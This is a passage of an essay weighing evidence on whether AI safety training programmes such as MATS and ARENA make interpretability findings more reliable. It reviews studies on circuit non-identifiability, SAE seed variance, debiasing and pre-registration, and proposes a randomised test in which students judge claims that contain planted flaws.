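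Thomas-Walters admits that most programmes are too small to do this alone and would need to pool their data. They would also need consent, or another legal basis, to reuse application scores. A commenter from ML4Good, another training programme, objected that this design only covers people near the cutoff, while ML4Good's top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined.

Other commenters suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, asked what anyone would gain from results that took 6 to 18 months to arrive. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks that giving the best mentors slightly weaker fellows until then could do serious harm. He also said that mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with. He says MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, so it still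 counts someone as a success if they would have entered the field a year later without the program. These are serious objections to random selection, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

To measure the reliability of research, though, either design would need a different outcome. Researchers would have to take papers by both groups, remove the names, and rerun the important experiments. That would take far more work than searching LinkedIn, and the people who didn't get in may have published very little to check.

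### Tests of the field's findings

Evidence that interpretability findings had become more reliable since 2022 might mean the teaching had helped, but recent papers mostly give new reasons for doubt. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an interpretability claim as a statistical claim about causes, and that better statistics alone won't be enough. Correcting for the number of comparisons fixed the problem in the original salmon study, but in interpretability, the paper argues, everything researchers record from a model's computation may still fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call such explanations non-identifiable, because more data of the same kind would never settle which one is right.

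*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, showed that several different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on", and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Two careful students could therefore study the same network, run every recommended causal test, and report different circuits. Each could correctly say that their circuit was sufficient for the behaviour, but not that it was the only one.

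In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For an SAE with about 131,000 directions, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the directions reappeared when the starting values changed. A student who finds a happiness direction in one SAE should therefore train another with different starting values and look for the direction there. If it's missing, it may still have a real effect on the model's output, but the student can't say that the model's list of concepts includes it.

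Neither study measures how often published findings are false or compares newcomers with experts. Nor does the earlier work on randomly weighted transformers and on SAE probes. Comparing newcomers with experts would be hard to do from published papers, because newcomers usually publish with their mentors. For instance, nobody could say how much of the credit for the patching-illusion paper belongs to each of Makelov, Lange and Nanda.

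Better habits might also leave these problems in place. Checking whether a happiness vector only tracks exclamation marks can rule out one explanation of the vector, but such checks can't make a circuit identifiable. Writing narrow claims helps more, because a student who claims only that one circuit is sufficient can still be right if another circuit is too.

### Similar habits in other fields

Psychologists have tested something close to Nanda's exercises. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These students still thought the study that agreed with them was better done, as did students who had no special instructions. The bias disappeared in a third group,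 who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

This supports Nanda's choice of exercises over general warnings. It also suggests a question for the happiness project: "If the random vector had done better on these 40 prompts, would I have accepted the result or looked for a bug?" But the students in the experiment judged other people's studies soon after reading the instruction. An interpretability student has to remember the question months later in the middle of a project and work out which experiment would answer it.

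The alternatives people consider also have to be plausible. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that explaining how some other outcome might happen reduced people's bias only if they found that outcome plausible, though it didn't have to be the direct opposite. A beginner who lists far-fetched objections may end up more confident than before, and beginners are the least able to tell which objections are far-fetched.

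The effects of training can last beyond the classroom. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, reports a study of 290 graduate students who each had one session of training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Depending on their timetables, students had the session before or after working on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them the case was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which a one-sided reading of the evidence favoured.

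This is the most encouraging result for MATS and ARENA, since nobody reminded the students to be careful. But it covers only one decision, and the case materials contained all the relevant evidence. Interpretability students often have to notice that the evidence they need doesn't exist yet.

The evidence on pre-registration is weaker than the practice's reputation suggests. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. In psychology, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results.

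Both differences are large, and pre-registration is a likely cause. But nobody assigned researchers to register or not. Medical practice also changed around 2000, and psychologists may save their riskier ideas for registered reports. A drop in positive results doesn't necessarily mean that a larger share of them are true. In both cases outsiders could compare the plan with the paper, but they can't do that with the private log that Nanda recommends.

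A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* gives a reason for caution about this evidence. It credited pre-registration and other careful practices for a high replication rate, but the journal retracted it in 2024, partly because the researchers hadn't pre-registered the analysis behind that claim.

### A study that could answer the question

A programme could test its teaching directly by giving students results that contain planted mistakes. Each student would get a set of short projects with a claim, the data, the code and a small model, and would have a few hours to decide which claims to believe. Half of the claims would be sound. The others would have flaws like these:

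| Claim | Planted flaw | A check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| This vector makes GPT-2's writing happier | A random vector of the same length works equally well | Steer with random vectors |
| This probe detects wrong answers | Tokens from the same answer are in both the training and test sets | Keep each answer's tokens together |
| This SAE direction stands for happiness | The label fits only the highest-scoring passages | Read a random sample |
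| This probe detects deception | Every deceptive answer follows an instruction to lie | Put true and false answers after the same instruction |

Half of the students, chosen at random, would learn the habits in the first week and the other half in the second, and all of them would take the test between the two weeks. Everyone would get the same teaching in the end, so nobody would lose a place or a mentor, and Kidd's objections to random selection wouldn't apply. Sellier and colleagues relied on a similar difference in timing, but here the organisers would set the timing.

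A study of the teaching would have to count false alarms as well as detections, because a student who rejects everything will catch every flaw. Suppose untaught students reject 40% of the flawed claims and 20% of the sound ones. If taught students reject 70% and 20%, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they reject 70% and 50%, both rates have risen by 30 points, and the students may only have become more suspicious, which would lead them to throw out good results.

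One run of ARENA probably wouldn't have enough students. Suppose the teaching raises the average detection rate from 40% to 60%, and individual students' rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. For an 80% chance of getting p < .05, the study would need about 26 students in each group, or two runs of ARENA. The stricter threshold of .005 would take about 44 in each group, or three runs. Students who had learned the habits might also pass them on to the other group before the test. To limit this, the organisers could hold the test on the last morning of the first week, or give the teaching to whole runs at random, though the second option would take many more runs.

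The sound claims may be the hardest part to prepare, because the organisers have to know they are true. They could use models with deliberately built-in mechanisms, such as those containing the circuits that Garriga-Alonso's MATS scholars constructed, or those trained to keep a secret word. The test should also include flaws that no lesson mentioned, because students could otherwise score well just by memorising a checklist.

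Finding a mistake in a stranger's work is easier than finding one in your own. In a second part, students could therefore get a dataset with a hidden confound, analyse it themselves and write up a claim. People who didn't know which group a student was in would judge whether the claim was false. The organisers could repeat this six months later, without telling students why, to learn whether the habits had lasted.

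The teaching also needs a baseline, such as a third group that gets no lessons in doubt but asks a language model what is wrong with each project. AI reviewers noticed many of the problems in the agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, so this group might do well at finding flaws in other people's claims. The second part would show whether the group's members went back and ran the missing experiment on their own.
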